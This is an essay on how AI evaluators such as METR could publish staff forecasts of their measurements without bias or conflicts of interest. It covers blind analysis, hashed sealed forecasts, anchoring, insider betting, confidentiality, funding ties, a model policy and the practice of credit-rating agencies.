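Particle physicists have a method for hiding a result from the people calculating it. Jeng describes how William Fairbank's group measured electric charges on small metal spheres and found values very close to zero and to plus and minus one-third of an electron's charge, as theory predicted for free quarks. Other laboratories found no free quarks. Fairbank's group then added a secret random number to its data, redid the calculations, and removed the number only at the end. The new values were 0.19 and 0.25 of an electron's charge, which fitted no major theory.

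A more elaborate version protected a 2021 measurement of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron, at Fermilab. As Isaac describes it, an outsider secretly changed the speed of the clock that timed the data, and each of six analysis groups worked with a further hidden shift. The groups finished their analyses and decided to publish before they learned the clock's true speed.

An evaluator could adapt these methods as follows.

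1. **Choose forecasters who will not measure.** They can work on policy, on other evaluations or on building future tasks. They should not tune the model, review its runs or decide when to publish.
2. **Freeze the plan.** Before the main runs, staff fix the time allowed for elicitation, the rules for restarts and token limits, the curve to fit and the standard for publication. The elicitation limit matters most, because the people doing that work have to know which model they are using and how well it is doing.
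3. **Check successes and failures alike.** If staff look for broken tasks among the failures, they should look equally hard at a random sample of successes.
4. **Hide the model and the forecast from reviewers.** A colleague removes names from the flagged runs and mixes in runs by older models. Reviewers may still recognize a model's style, so they should record a guess at its identity, and the evaluator should publish how often they were right.
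5. **Hide the horizon.** A script multiplies it by a secret factor, say between one half and two, and shows analysts only the result. They settle every remaining question and decide whether to publish, and then a colleague reveals the factor.
6. **Log every departure.** Staff record each change to the plan, the reason for it, and whether they had seen any results when they made it.

Hiding the horizon would work less well for METR than for physicists. Someone who knows that a model solved most of the eight-hour tasks can guess its horizon without running the script, so analysts should not see overall success rates until the end. Staff who watched the runs will have a fair idea of the horizon anyway. Hiding it from the person who approves publication would still be useful, since that person doesn't need to read the runs.

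For a small organization, the main constraint is staff. METR already needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation, and it skips some models for lack of capacity. If reviewers flag 100 of about 1,000 runs and take 15 minutes on each, a second person would need another 25 hours to judge them all. Removing names and mixing in older runs would add to that. Keeping forecasters away from the measurement may be even harder, since they are often the same people who do the measuring. One compromise is to let people forecast models they won't test themselves, and to bar them only from the review and the decision to publish.

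The written plan, the log and the script take little work, and an evaluator could adopt them immediately. Blind review takes more time, and the clinical evidence leaves real doubt about how much it would help. METR could find out by taking a few hundred runs its reviewers have already judged, removing the names and verdicts, and asking new reviewers to judge them. If the horizons hardly changed, METR could reasonably spend the time testing more models instead.

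## When to release the forecast, and in what form

Even if an evaluator withholds a forecast from the people who run the test, it still has to decide when to release the forecast to outsiders.

| Release | What outsiders can check | Who might react before the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | The forecast and its date | Policymakers, other forecasters, developers and the evaluator's own staff |
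| Sealed | The forecast and its date, but only after the evaluator reveals the text | Staff who know the forecast |
| With the result, unsealed | The forecast, but not its date | Staff who know the forecast |

None of these options proves that the forecasters did not already know the result. METR published its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 nearly seven weeks after making them, so a forecast dated in between would have come before the publication but after the measurement. Staff should therefore finalize their forecasts before they get access to the model. The developer could confirm when access began.

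### How to seal a forecast

Long before computers, people could prove that they knew something without revealing it. Robert Hooke first published the law of springs as the anagram "ceiiinosssttuv" and later gave the solution, *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). The weakness of an anagram is that the same letters may spell more than one sentence.

A cryptographic hash function works better. It turns any text into a short string, which is 64 letters and digits long for the common function SHA-256. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that give the same string. An evaluator can use it as follows.

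1. Write the forecast in full, including the exact question, the probability and the date.
2. Add a long random string, generated by a computer.
3. Compute the hash of the forecast and the random string together.
4. Post the hash in public, somewhere that shows the date and doesn't allow edits.
5. After the result is in, publish the forecast and the random string. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare it with the one posted earlier.

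*Staking Claims with Scheduled Tweets* (Eden, 2020) describes doing this on Twitter, where the first attempts failed because of stray spaces. To avoid that problem, an evaluator should hash a saved file and later publish the same file. It can also have a timestamping service sign the hash together with the time. One suggestion in the forum thread *Is there a convenient way to make sealed predictions* is to mail yourself a letter and rely on the postmark, but this proves little because someone could mail an unsealed envelope and fill it later.

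The random string stops people from guessing the forecast from its hash. Suppose an evaluator hashes only the sentence "The 50% time horizon at the end of 2027 will be 200 hours." A trader could hash the same sentence with every whole number from 1 to 1,000 and find the match in a fraction of a second. Trying a thousand different wordings as well would take only a little longer. But a random string of 32 hexadecimal characters has 16³², or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years. The evaluator has to keep the string secret until the reveal and must not lose it, because without it nobody can check the forecast against the hash.

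A random string doesn't prevent an evaluator from sealing many forecasts and revealing only the accurate ones. Five yes-or-no questions have 2⁵, or 32, possible sets of answers, so someone who seals all 32 is certain to have a perfect set to reveal. Eden points out that two contradictory messages are enough. In *Predic-tweet*, shabda compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the ones that worked. Selective revealing can also happen without dishonesty, since staff who seal twenty forecasts in a year may just forget to open the embarrassing ones.

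The evaluator should put every forecast from a round into one file and post a single hash of it. The hash will match only if the evaluator reveals the whole file. The evaluator should also publish the questions and the number of forecasts at the start, and name one place where it posts all its hashes. Outsiders can then see when a reveal is overdue and ignore any hash posted elsewhere.

Existing tools do parts of this. George's *Sealed Predictions* describes a website that shows the topic of each sealed claim, forbids deletion and opens the claim automatically on a set date, although George could read claims early. Metaculus, a forecasting website, hashes all its forecasts every day, combines the hashes step by step into a single hash called a Merkle root, and posts it. This works well for showing that nobody has altered a large public archive, but less well for sealed forecasts, because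 whoever holds the full set can prove that one forecast belongs to it while hiding the rest.

An evaluator could also give up control over when its forecast is revealed. drand's *Timelock Encryption* describes a network of organizations that jointly releases a new value at each scheduled time. A file can be encrypted so that the value for a chosen date unlocks it, and from then on anyone can open it, even if the forecaster no longer wants them to. The network in use started with 18 organizations running 22 computers. If enough of them colluded, they could open files early, and if the network shut down, files due to open after that would stay locked. For a forecast sealed for a year, depositing a second copy with a university library would be enough protection against a shutdown.

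### What an early number does to other people's estimates

Publishing before the test exposes outsiders to anchoring, the pull of a number they have already seen. Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The Anchoring Effect in Real Estate Decisions*, recount the classic demonstration by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants watched a wheel of fortune that the experimenters had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The average answer was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. Researchers often measure this with an anchoring index:

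anchoring index = difference between the average estimates / difference between the anchors

Here it is 20/55, or 36%. People who ignored the anchor would score zero, and people who simply repeated it would score 100%.

An evaluator's forecast is more like the asking price of a house than a wheel of fortune, because it carries some information. In 1987, Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale asked 47 estate agents and 54 students to value a house. Everyone toured it and received the same information, including recent sales nearby, except that the listing price took one of four values. The agents had an average of nine years' experience. *Psychological pitfall in pricing properties* (Lin, 2015) reports that agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. The difference between these valuations is 49% of the difference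 between the listing prices, which gives an index of 49%.

Kazak and colleagues ran a similar test on 170 Polish property professionals, using a written description of a flat. Five experts who saw no asking price had valued it at 217,000 złoty on average. The professionals gave an average of 195,882 złoty when the description included an asking price of 139,000, and 267,508 when it was 295,000, for an index of 46%. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* (Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues, 2019) reports an index of 67% for agents and 86% for students, so expertise may reduce anchoring somewhat.

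Kazak and colleagues' analysis can't really support their conclusion that experience gives no protection. They found no correlation between experience and valuation error, but they counted overestimates as positive and underestimates as negative. Even if veterans resisted both the high and the low price better than beginners did, their smaller errors would still largely cancel out, and the correlation could be close to zero.

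People may also fail to notice the anchoring effect. *On Anchoring Effects in Negotiations* (2012) describes an experiment of this kind in which agents had an anchoring index of 41% and business students 48%. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but the agents denied this and were proud of their ability to ignore the price.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found that anchors shifted estimates by about 0.8 standard deviations, still a large effect after correction for publication bias. The effect was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, people had incentives, or researchers took steps to reduce the bias. *Anchoring in Economics* examined 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept and found a moderate effect, weaker than early studies had reported. Because an evaluator's forecast is not a random number, its anchoring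 effect should be among the stronger ones. Outside forecasters with money or a score at stake may resist anchoring better than officials who skim a briefing.

Readers are sensible to adjust their views somewhat towards an expert forecast, and someone who knows little about AI should probably move a long way towards the view of METR's staff. Readers go wrong when they assume the staff know more than they do. The staff's poll on the 2026 time horizon came out close to the prices on a play-money market, so a reader who took it for inside knowledge would have given it too much weight.

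Forecasters can also herd, moving towards one another or towards a prominent estimate until their agreement is no longer independent evidence. Kazak and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment in which Brzezicka and Wiśniewski put students in groups of six and secretly told five members to push the sixth, the leader, towards a false property price. In a city where the true price was 4,500 złoty per square metre, the five argued for less than 3,500 or more than 5,500. The leaders tended to follow the group instead of their own analysis. This is only weak evidence about published forecasts, because people feel much more pressure from five others insisting in unison than from a number on a website.

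Forecasts of METR's results show a hint of something similar. At the time of the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the longest measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and experts, superforecasters and the public gave similar forecasts for the end of 2026. Their median dates for the horizon reaching eight hours were 2030, 2028 and 2037 respectively. The groups agreed more closely when a recent measurement was a natural starting point, but that may simply be because people usually disagree more about the distant future.

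Herding would matter because surveying more people can't correct it. Suppose METR's staff publish a forecast that is four times too high, and each outside forecaster moves 46% of the way towards it on a logarithmic scale. Even if the forecasters' own errors cancel out, their average will be too high by a factor of 4^0.46, or about 1.9, however many of them there are.

Publishing staff forecasts could also make opinions circular. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original version of the AI Futures Project's model relied on METR's time horizon measurements to predict when AI would automate coding. If such models also used forecasts by METR's staff, the staff might later see the models' output as independent support for their own opinions. A trader has already pasted the staff poll into a prediction market on METR's results. Outside forecasters can protect themselves by writing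 down a number before they read the evaluator's, much as Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed less to the group after writing down their own answers.

### Policymakers and developers

Policymakers have the best reason to want forecasts early. An official who has to decide in June whether to pay for a secure testing facility can't use a forecast that stays sealed until December. METR's late-2025 projection was useful because it addressed whether OpenAI's models might become dangerous within about six months. The risk is that people keep using the first number, for example in briefings, after the measurement has contradicted it. An evaluator should therefore publish early when someone could act on the forecast, and can seal forecasts whose main use is to build a track record.

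Developers might treat a forecast as a target. If an evaluator's staff publicly expect a horizon of 100 hours, a developer may want to announce 120, and could train its model on tasks similar to the evaluator's to get there. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation and industry ministry (ISED), warns that developers can optimize their models for known evaluation methods and datasets. No developer is known to have done this in response to a staff forecast. Developers can already get a target from METR's trend line, so a forecast close to the trend adds little.

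Forecasts about individual secret tasks are riskier to publish because they describe the test. A developer who read "We give the next model a 30% chance of rebuilding this video game" would know what to practice. Evaluators should seal these forecasts and, if they plan to reuse the task, reveal only a general description and the score.

### Names, averages and distributions

A forecast under an employee's own name is the easiest to hold someone to. Readers can follow that person's record and see corrections, as when Cotra said within weeks that her January forecasts were too conservative. Readers may still attribute the number to the employer, though a disclaimer helps. GovAI, a research organization, states on its blog posts, including Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, that they give their authors' views, not the organization's. Requiring names may also discourage junior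 staff from publicly contradicting senior colleagues.

Publishing an anonymous average makes it easier for staff to disagree but hides how much they did. Suppose one of the ten people behind the 29% average in METR's poll had said 97%. Without that person, the average would have been 21%. With so few volunteers, the average depends heavily on who chose to answer. People can also easily shorten "the average of ten volunteers at METR" to "METR expects", and anyone who sees only the shorter version won't know that the figure came from ten volunteers. After Jurkovic's earlier poll, on the date of AGI, a reader had to ask whether "more than half of METR employees" was just the share of staff who had responded.

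The mean is a worse summary when people forecast a quantity instead of a probability. If nine people expect a horizon of 20 hours and one expects 2,000, the median is 20 hours, but the mean is 218, which none of them believes.

Publishing each person's full distribution avoids most of these problems. Staff can use fixed pseudonyms, such as Forecaster A and Forecaster B, so that outsiders can score them over several years without learning who they are, though colleagues in a small organization may guess anyway. Journalists will still want a single number, so the evaluator can give them the median, along with the range and the number of people it asked.

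The Canadian guidance doesn't mention staff forecasts. ISED published it in a series by members of an international network of government bodies that work on AI evaluation. It asks evaluators to be as transparent as they safely can, and at a minimum to report

- what the evaluation is for and which uses of the model it covers,
- the method, and the model version and settings,
- the uncertainty and limitations of the results,
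- potential conflicts of interest.

To address conflicts of interest, ISED wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer and their "interests in the evaluation". An employee who has publicly forecast a result arguably has an interest in it, but the guidance doesn't include forecasts among those interests.

ISED also lists what to withhold, including dangerous technical details, ways to bypass a model's safeguards, and test questions that might end up in training data. It suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to developers. An evaluator could do the same with forecasts by publishing a hash of each one and giving the text to a government institute if the forecast bears on an urgent danger.

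A public disclosure might read as follows, with invented figures:

> On January 12, 2027, before we had access to the model, we asked all 40 technical staff to forecast its 50% time horizon on our current task suite. Fourteen answered, without seeing one another's forecasts. Their median estimates ranged from 30 to 400 hours, and the median of those estimates was 60. None of the fourteen will run or review the test. The attached file gives every forecast under a fixed pseudonym, and its hash matches the one we posted that day. These are personal opinions. We have no official forecast, and these figures are not meant as a target or a safety limit. An outside resolver will settle the question by April 30.

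### Testing predictions on held-out results

Forecasts about future models take months to score. Chan proposes a quicker test of judgement, the prediction evaluation. Someone runs a first set of tests on a model and gives the results to an actor, such as the developer's evaluation team. The actor predicts how the same model will do on a second set of tests, and a judge grades the predictions. A team that can't predict the second set of results probably can't predict how the model will behave after public release.

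In Chan's main example, a developer needs a regulator's permission to release a model.

1. The regulator builds new tests of the same general kind as the developer's, with more varied inputs.
2. It puts the developer in a monitored environment where nobody can run those tests on the model.
3. It describes the new tests in detail.
4. The developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed on each one.
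5. The regulator compares the predictions with the results. If they are poor, it might ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

The monitoring is meant to stop the developer from secretly running the tests and reporting the results as predictions. Chan also suggests limiting how much the developer knows about the tests and how much time, computing power or model access it gets. The limits shouldn't be so strict that even a well-understood model is impossible to predict. If the developer runs the second set of tests itself, someone has to make sure it doesn't adjust the results to fit its predictions.

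Underestimating a model is usually the more dangerous error, so a regulator might penalize it more heavily. Chan notes that developers would then have a strong incentive to overestimate. The regulator could also grade their reasoning, or penalize developers who consistently overestimate.

Chan treats an accuracy of about 50% on yes-or-no questions as a sign of poor understanding, but a much higher score can reflect just as little understanding. If a model succeeds on 90 of 100 tests, someone who answers "yes" every time is right 90% of the time. Chan also proposes a better standard, which compares the actor with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and how much computing power went into training it. Asking for probabilities would also help, since a yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish 55% confidence from 99%.

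Chan is unsure whether the exercise is worth the trouble. A developer that doubts its tests could run more of them instead of making predictions. People might also be so uniformly bad at these predictions that grading individual teams would reveal little. It is also unclear how feasible it is to predict results without running the model, and who should administer the exercise. Chan recommends that organizations already testing models try it internally first, where little is at stake.

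Evaluators could start by testing their staff's forecasts privately. For example, METR could run a model on the 228 tasks of suite 1.1, show staff the results for half of them, and collect their probability forecasts for the rest before anyone looks at those results. METR could score the forecasts the same day, and outsiders would not see them and anchor on them. But the scores would measure how well staff understand a model that METR has already begun to test, which is a different skill from predicting what next year's models will do.

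## Betting, confidential access and funding as conflicts of interest

A forecast is hard to trust if the forecaster has bet on the result, has already seen the model, or works for an organization that relies on the developer, even if the forecast is sealed and the forecaster won't run the test. These are conflicts of interest, meaning that something other than the evidence could sway people's judgement or lead others to suspect that it had. An evaluator can forbid some of them, such as bets, but can only disclose others, such as an employee's hope of being proved right.

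### Bets on a result

Suppose a contract trading at 30 cents pays $1 if METR publishes a time horizon above 40 hours by the end of the year. An employee who has seen an unpublished result of 45 hours can buy 10,000 contracts for $3,000 and collect $10,000 when the result comes out. A colleague who reviews runs for cheating could change the result itself. In the earlier toy example, changing the verdict on two of 60 runs moved a two-hour horizon by 20 to 30 minutes, which is enough to change the outcome of a bet on a nearby threshold.

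Knowing when an evaluator will publish can be enough to make a profitable bet, even without knowledge of any model. METR's November update came too late for Manifold's market on the best horizon by August 2026, so anyone who knew METR's publication schedule could have bet against the highest brackets. There is no sign that anyone did, and the market uses play money.

Traders on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket have bet real money on which company will have the top-ranked AI model at the end of a month. The markets settle these bets using the leaderboard of LMArena, an evaluator that ranks models by users' votes.

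Publishing forecasts gives staff another way to make money, which works even if the forecast is wrong. An employee could buy the 30-cent contracts, publish a forecast of very fast progress, and sell once other traders have pushed the price up to 45 cents. Staff forecasts do reach people who bet, as Jurkovic's staff poll did.

According to Semafor's *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), OpenAI changed its policy to clearly ban staff from betting on confidential information, then fired a worker who broke the rule. Semafor contacted more than 100 firms, including law firms and banks, and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets. At Google, someone who knew the figures apparently bet on the company's list of the top searches of 2025, and Google had no comment. That case is the closest to an evaluator's, because Google itself published the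 list that settled the bets.

In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission oversees exchanges such as Kalshi. Its Rule 180.1, in force since 2011, forbids trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty to keep it confidential. Trading with better information than others isn't illegal in itself. For example, a farmer can trade corn futures while knowing how the farm's own crop is doing. Whether an evaluator's employee had broken the rule would therefore depend largely on the employee's duties to the evaluator and the developer. A written ban on trading makes such a duty much easier to prove. Kalshi's rules also generally bar employees of an organization from trading contracts that settle on its data.

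The law firm Ropes & Gray, which has advised companies on this risk, says an employee might misuse either information that clients shared in confidence or the company's own research and analysis. For an evaluator, the first would include what an unreleased model can do, and the second the difficulty of a new task suite or the date of the next update. The firm argues that betting on either amounts to theft from the client or the employer. It also warns that the systems companies use to approve employees' share trades don't cover prediction markets, so nobody would notice the bet.

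The simplest rule for an evaluator is to ban staff from trading on anything that depends on its results, as credit-rating agencies ban analysts from trading in what they rate. The ban should include shares in the developers the evaluator tests, since a surprising evaluation could change their price. It should also include play-money markets, because the timing of a trade can reveal confidential information. If an employee suddenly bets that a result will be above 40 hours, other traders can guess that the employee has just learned something.

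Such a ban has a drawback, because betting makes people think harder about what they really believe. An evaluator can get some of the same benefit by paying forecasters for accuracy, as METR did with the outside experts in its coding trial. But it should not offer these prizes to staff who run or review the test, because a prize for a correct forecast would give them a small financial stake in the result.

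### What an insider's forecast can give away

A forecast can reveal confidential information even if nobody profits from it. If METR's staff publish a median forecast of 60 hours in March and 150 hours in April, with no public news in between, readers may reasonably conclude that the staff have seen a strong new model. Competitors would then learn something the model's developer had shared in confidence.

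METR's confidentiality policy, which it described in February 2026, sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed". At the restricted end, only the researchers directly involved may know what a non-public model can do, who made it and when METR will test it, and only they can see what the model writes. They refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as "playful-panda lab". More staff can see METR's own tasks and methods, much of which METR eventually publishes. New staff practise answering sensitive questions in live mock interviews.

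METR's policy limits what staff may say about developers. They may repeat specific public findings, for instance that one lab's model did better than another's on METR's tests. But outside official communication, METR asks them to avoid sweeping claims, such as that no lab is close to being able to do a certain task. A personal forecast that no model will do the task by June is quite close to such a claim. METR's late-2025 prediction that agents would keep failing most 20-hour tasks for six months appeared in an official report, which fits the policy better than an employee's post would.

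The policy also lists mistakes staff could easily make, including "forecasting on public prediction markets about topics we may have inside knowledge of". Sensitive names in calendar events and poor soundproofing are on the same list, so METR's concern here is that staff will leak information, whether or not they profit from it. The published extracts don't mention forecasts in blog posts or staff polls, which can leak information in the same way.

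The list also includes confirming that METR doesn't have access to something. If staff say "no, we haven't seen that model" whenever it is true, refusing to answer means that they have. A forecaster who stays silent can reveal access in the same way.

Suppose an evaluator polls its staff every month and excuses anyone who is testing an unreleased model. One forecaster is testing such a model in a fifth of all months, and otherwise misses one poll in ten because of holidays or illness. When this forecaster doesn't answer, the chance that they are testing an unreleased model is

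0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 71%

If two colleagues always test models together but take holidays independently, and both are missing, the chance rises to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or 96%. Fixed pseudonyms don't solve this, because readers can still see the gap and infer that somebody at the evaluator has a new model to test.

The evaluator could instead choose its public panel at the start of the year from people who won't have access to unreleased models that year, and keep the same panel all year. Everyone else can submit sealed forecasts, which the evaluator opens after the relevant models are public. If the evaluator doesn't announce who has submitted one, nobody can infer anything from a missing name.

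A standing rule also helps with disclosure. Readers want to know whether a forecaster had inside knowledge, but under METR's policy an employee shouldn't answer "I had no access to the new model". The evaluator can say instead that nobody on its public panel is allowed access to unreleased models during the year. That statement is true whether or not the evaluator itself has access to such a model, so it doesn't reveal which is the case.

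When Cotra forecast in March that the horizon would exceed 100 hours, readers couldn't tell whether she had relied only on public evidence or also on something she had seen at work. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for an assessment that ran from February 16 to March 16. Cotra gave public reasons for her forecast, and nothing suggests that she used confidential information.

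The problem has become harder since then. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a team from METR had started to receive access similar to an employee's. Jurkovic, who ran the 2025 staff poll, has also worked with confidential material. The only source for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was Anthropic's internal risk report. None of this affects the 2025 poll, but if METR polled its staff about 2027, it would have to consider whether any of these people should answer in public.

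Developers may also control some of what a forecaster with access can publish. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions. Anthropic did redact evidence from METR's later study of its AI research, and METR reports that the stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. That aim is legitimate, but if a developer could remove staff forecasts on the same grounds, the public record would contain only the forecasts it had allowed. This is another reason to draw the public panel from people who have seen nothing that a developer could ask to redact.

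### Funding, access and friends

An evaluator that depends on a developer for money or access may be suspected of making forecasts that suit the developer, though it isn't always obvious which forecasts those would be. A company trying to raise money might like a forecast that its next model will work alone for a month. The same company might prefer a forecast of a much shorter time when legislators are deciding whether such models need a licence. Readers therefore can't just correct for a known bias, as they might with a drug company's forecast for its own drug.

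The best-known funding dispute at an AI evaluator is about Epoch AI's FrontierMath. Epoch AI announced the test in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. It acknowledged OpenAI's support on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on the test. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, although it had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have pushed harder to be open.

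None of this shows that OpenAI's score was inflated. If an Epoch AI employee had publicly predicted in early December that the best score would jump from 2% to over 20% within the month, the forecast would have been right. But once the funding became public, many readers would have assumed that the employee had inside information or was promoting a sponsor. An evaluator should therefore name its funders when it publishes a forecast, and say whether any of them can see the test. If a contract forbids these disclosures, the evaluator shouldn't publish forecasts about that test.

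METR has stricter rules on money. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its money comes from foundations and individual donors, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. Developers do give it "significant free tokens", which let it run their models without paying.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't independent. Gyges points out that METR's free tokens are worth a lot of money, since tokens are the main product AI companies sell. METR also received ten million dollars through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved knew the money would end up at METR, but admits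 to having no proof.

Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit. METR works inside Anthropic only with the company's permission, so unlike a bank regulator, it can't force the company to do anything.

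METR's dependence on access is a more serious conflict of interest than its funding. A donor several steps removed who owns shares in Anthropic has few obvious ways to influence a staff member's forecast of a time horizon. METR stands by the conclusions of its Frontier Risk Report, but wrote in an accompanying note that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the assessment and some smaller decisions. METR let companies leave the process silently and had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It said it also sometimes left out an unflattering claim, but only when the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.

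METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies. Staff forecasts could easily invite them, for instance if staff predicted that Google's next model would fall behind OpenAI's. An evaluator worried about its relationships with these companies would be tempted to drop or soften those forecasts. It can avoid the temptation by fixing the questions in advance and asking the same ones about every developer.

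Anthropic's published criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence. To count as independent, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on funding, but anyone who relies on a company's models, tokens and internal documents depends on it operationally to some degree. The company under evaluation also decides who is independent enough to evaluate it, which is awkward.

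Other evaluators do take developers' money. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an agreement for evaluators from Accenture, a consulting firm, to work inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic will pay Accenture but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps other businesses adopt AI, so a forecast of rapid progress from its staff could also serve as advertising.

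Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains why an evaluator might prefer to be paid. Apollo generally asks the organizations it works for to pay the market rate, as more established industries do. It refuses payment that depends on an evaluation's outcome, and it refuses other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Anyone with a financial interest in a developer has to stay out of evaluations of that developer. These rules don't mention forecasts, but the last one could easily be extended to them.

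Staff also move between evaluators and developers. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traces many of these moves, and shared funders, among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. The Forum's standard for independent evaluations, AEF-1, includes a question about whether any evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that this question doesn't cover people who have just left a developer or are about to join one. Citing METR's disclosures, Bak-Coleman notes that the answer was "No" for METR's Anthropic assessment, even though one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

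Someone hoping for a job at Anthropic might hesitate to forecast that its next model will disappoint. People who recently left a developer may be too quick to predict disappointment if they left angry, or may know too much about its plans. Scientific journals deal with such conflicts by asking about past interests as well as present ones. *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

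Bak-Coleman quotes a broader test from METR's own policy. Staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This test works for forecasts too, but METR's staff have to guess what the outsider would think. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, which would at least let an outsider judge them.

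Strict conflict-of-interest rules are hard for a small organization to follow. Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35. If everyone with a close friend at Anthropic had to withdraw from work on Anthropic, there might not be enough people left to do it. Keeping the same people off a forecasting panel is much easier, since a panel can manage with ten members and no evaluation has to stop.

In September 2026, the US public broadcaster NPR reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators, while many questions remained about the field's independence and the state of its science (Huo, 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*).

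### Wanting to be right

Staff may want a forecast to come true because they made it, or because they have publicly warned about what it describes. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is still at an early stage, and that it is hard to say with confidence how high the risk could be, even over the next few months. She says these views are her own, not her employer's. A sudden jump in METR's next measurement would make her views look more convincing, so a critic could say she has an interest in seeing one.

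The same criticism applies to METR as an organization. METR says on its website that humanity could lose control of advanced AI systems and that the world needs early warnings. Alarming results make this mission look more urgent and could attract donations. METR did prominently report the slowdown in its coding trial, which an organization that only wanted alarming results could have played down, but one example doesn't prove that METR is impartial.

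Staff have these conflicts of interest whether or not they publish forecasts, so I think a ban on publishing would mostly just hide the conflicts from readers. Readers who know what staff believe can look more carefully at the decisions those beliefs might have affected. Bets are an exception, because an organization can remove that conflict by forbidding staff to bet.

A forecast can also turn out wrong because developers act on its warning. Cotra's essay mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. If staff predict a 500-hour horizon and developers respond by pausing training, the prediction may fail. Staff who want such a pause may be happy to be wrong. To account for this, they can make a second forecast that applies only if no leading developer pauses training before the deadline.

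### A model policy

The policy below bans bets and mostly relies on disclosure to handle beliefs and past jobs. Its time limits are a matter of judgement. A small evaluator could hardly exclude everyone who had worked at a developer in the past four years, so the policy requires disclosure for that period but exclusion for only one year.

> Staff may not bet, with real or play money, on any result we measure or any forecast we may publish. They may not hold or trade shares in a developer we test, or pass information to anyone else who might trade on it. We may pay prizes for accurate forecasts, but only to people who have no part in running, reviewing or publishing the test. Each January we choose a public forecasting panel, whose members will have no access to unreleased models or developers' confidential information that year. If a member needs such access, we stop publishing the whole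 panel's forecasts until the next scheduled panel. We also skip some rounds at random so that a gap reveals little. Other staff may make sealed forecasts. We open them all once the models concerned are public, and we don't reveal beforehand who has made one. Nobody may forecast a developer's results for us if they have worked for that developer or a direct competitor in the past year, are discussing a job with either, or have a partner or close relative at either. With every forecast, we publish the forecasters' jobs and consulting work for AI developers over the past four years, and any public campaigning on AI policy. If they use pseudonyms, we publish this for the panel as a whole. We also name any developer that gives us money, free use of its models or special access, and say whether it can see the test questions. We sign no contract that prevents this. No developer may approve, change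 or delay the public panel's forecasts. An outside reviewer checks once a year that we have followed these rules and publishes the findings.

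## How credit-rating agencies handle advance signals

Credit-rating agencies routinely announce the likely direction of their next rating decision. Regulators allow them to do this in public but restrict what they may tell clients privately. These rules are therefore a useful model for an evaluator that wants to forecast its own results.

### Ratings, outlooks and watchlists

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, given as a grade on a fixed scale. Moody's, one of the three largest agencies, has 21 grades, from Aaa for the safest borrowers down to C. According to Moody's *Code of Professional Conduct*, its ratings forecast how likely a bond is to default and how much investors would lose if it did. Moody's gives its public ratings to all investors at the same time, free of charge. The borrower usually pays for the rating, which gives the agency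 a reason to grade generously.

Many funds are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so a downgrade can force them to sell. *Informational Value of Corporate Issuer Credit Ratings* (Rijken and Altman, 2008) argues that the rating agencies Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) keep their ratings stable because such investors prefer it. A stable rating can lag behind a firm's real condition, so agencies also issue two kinds of advance signal.

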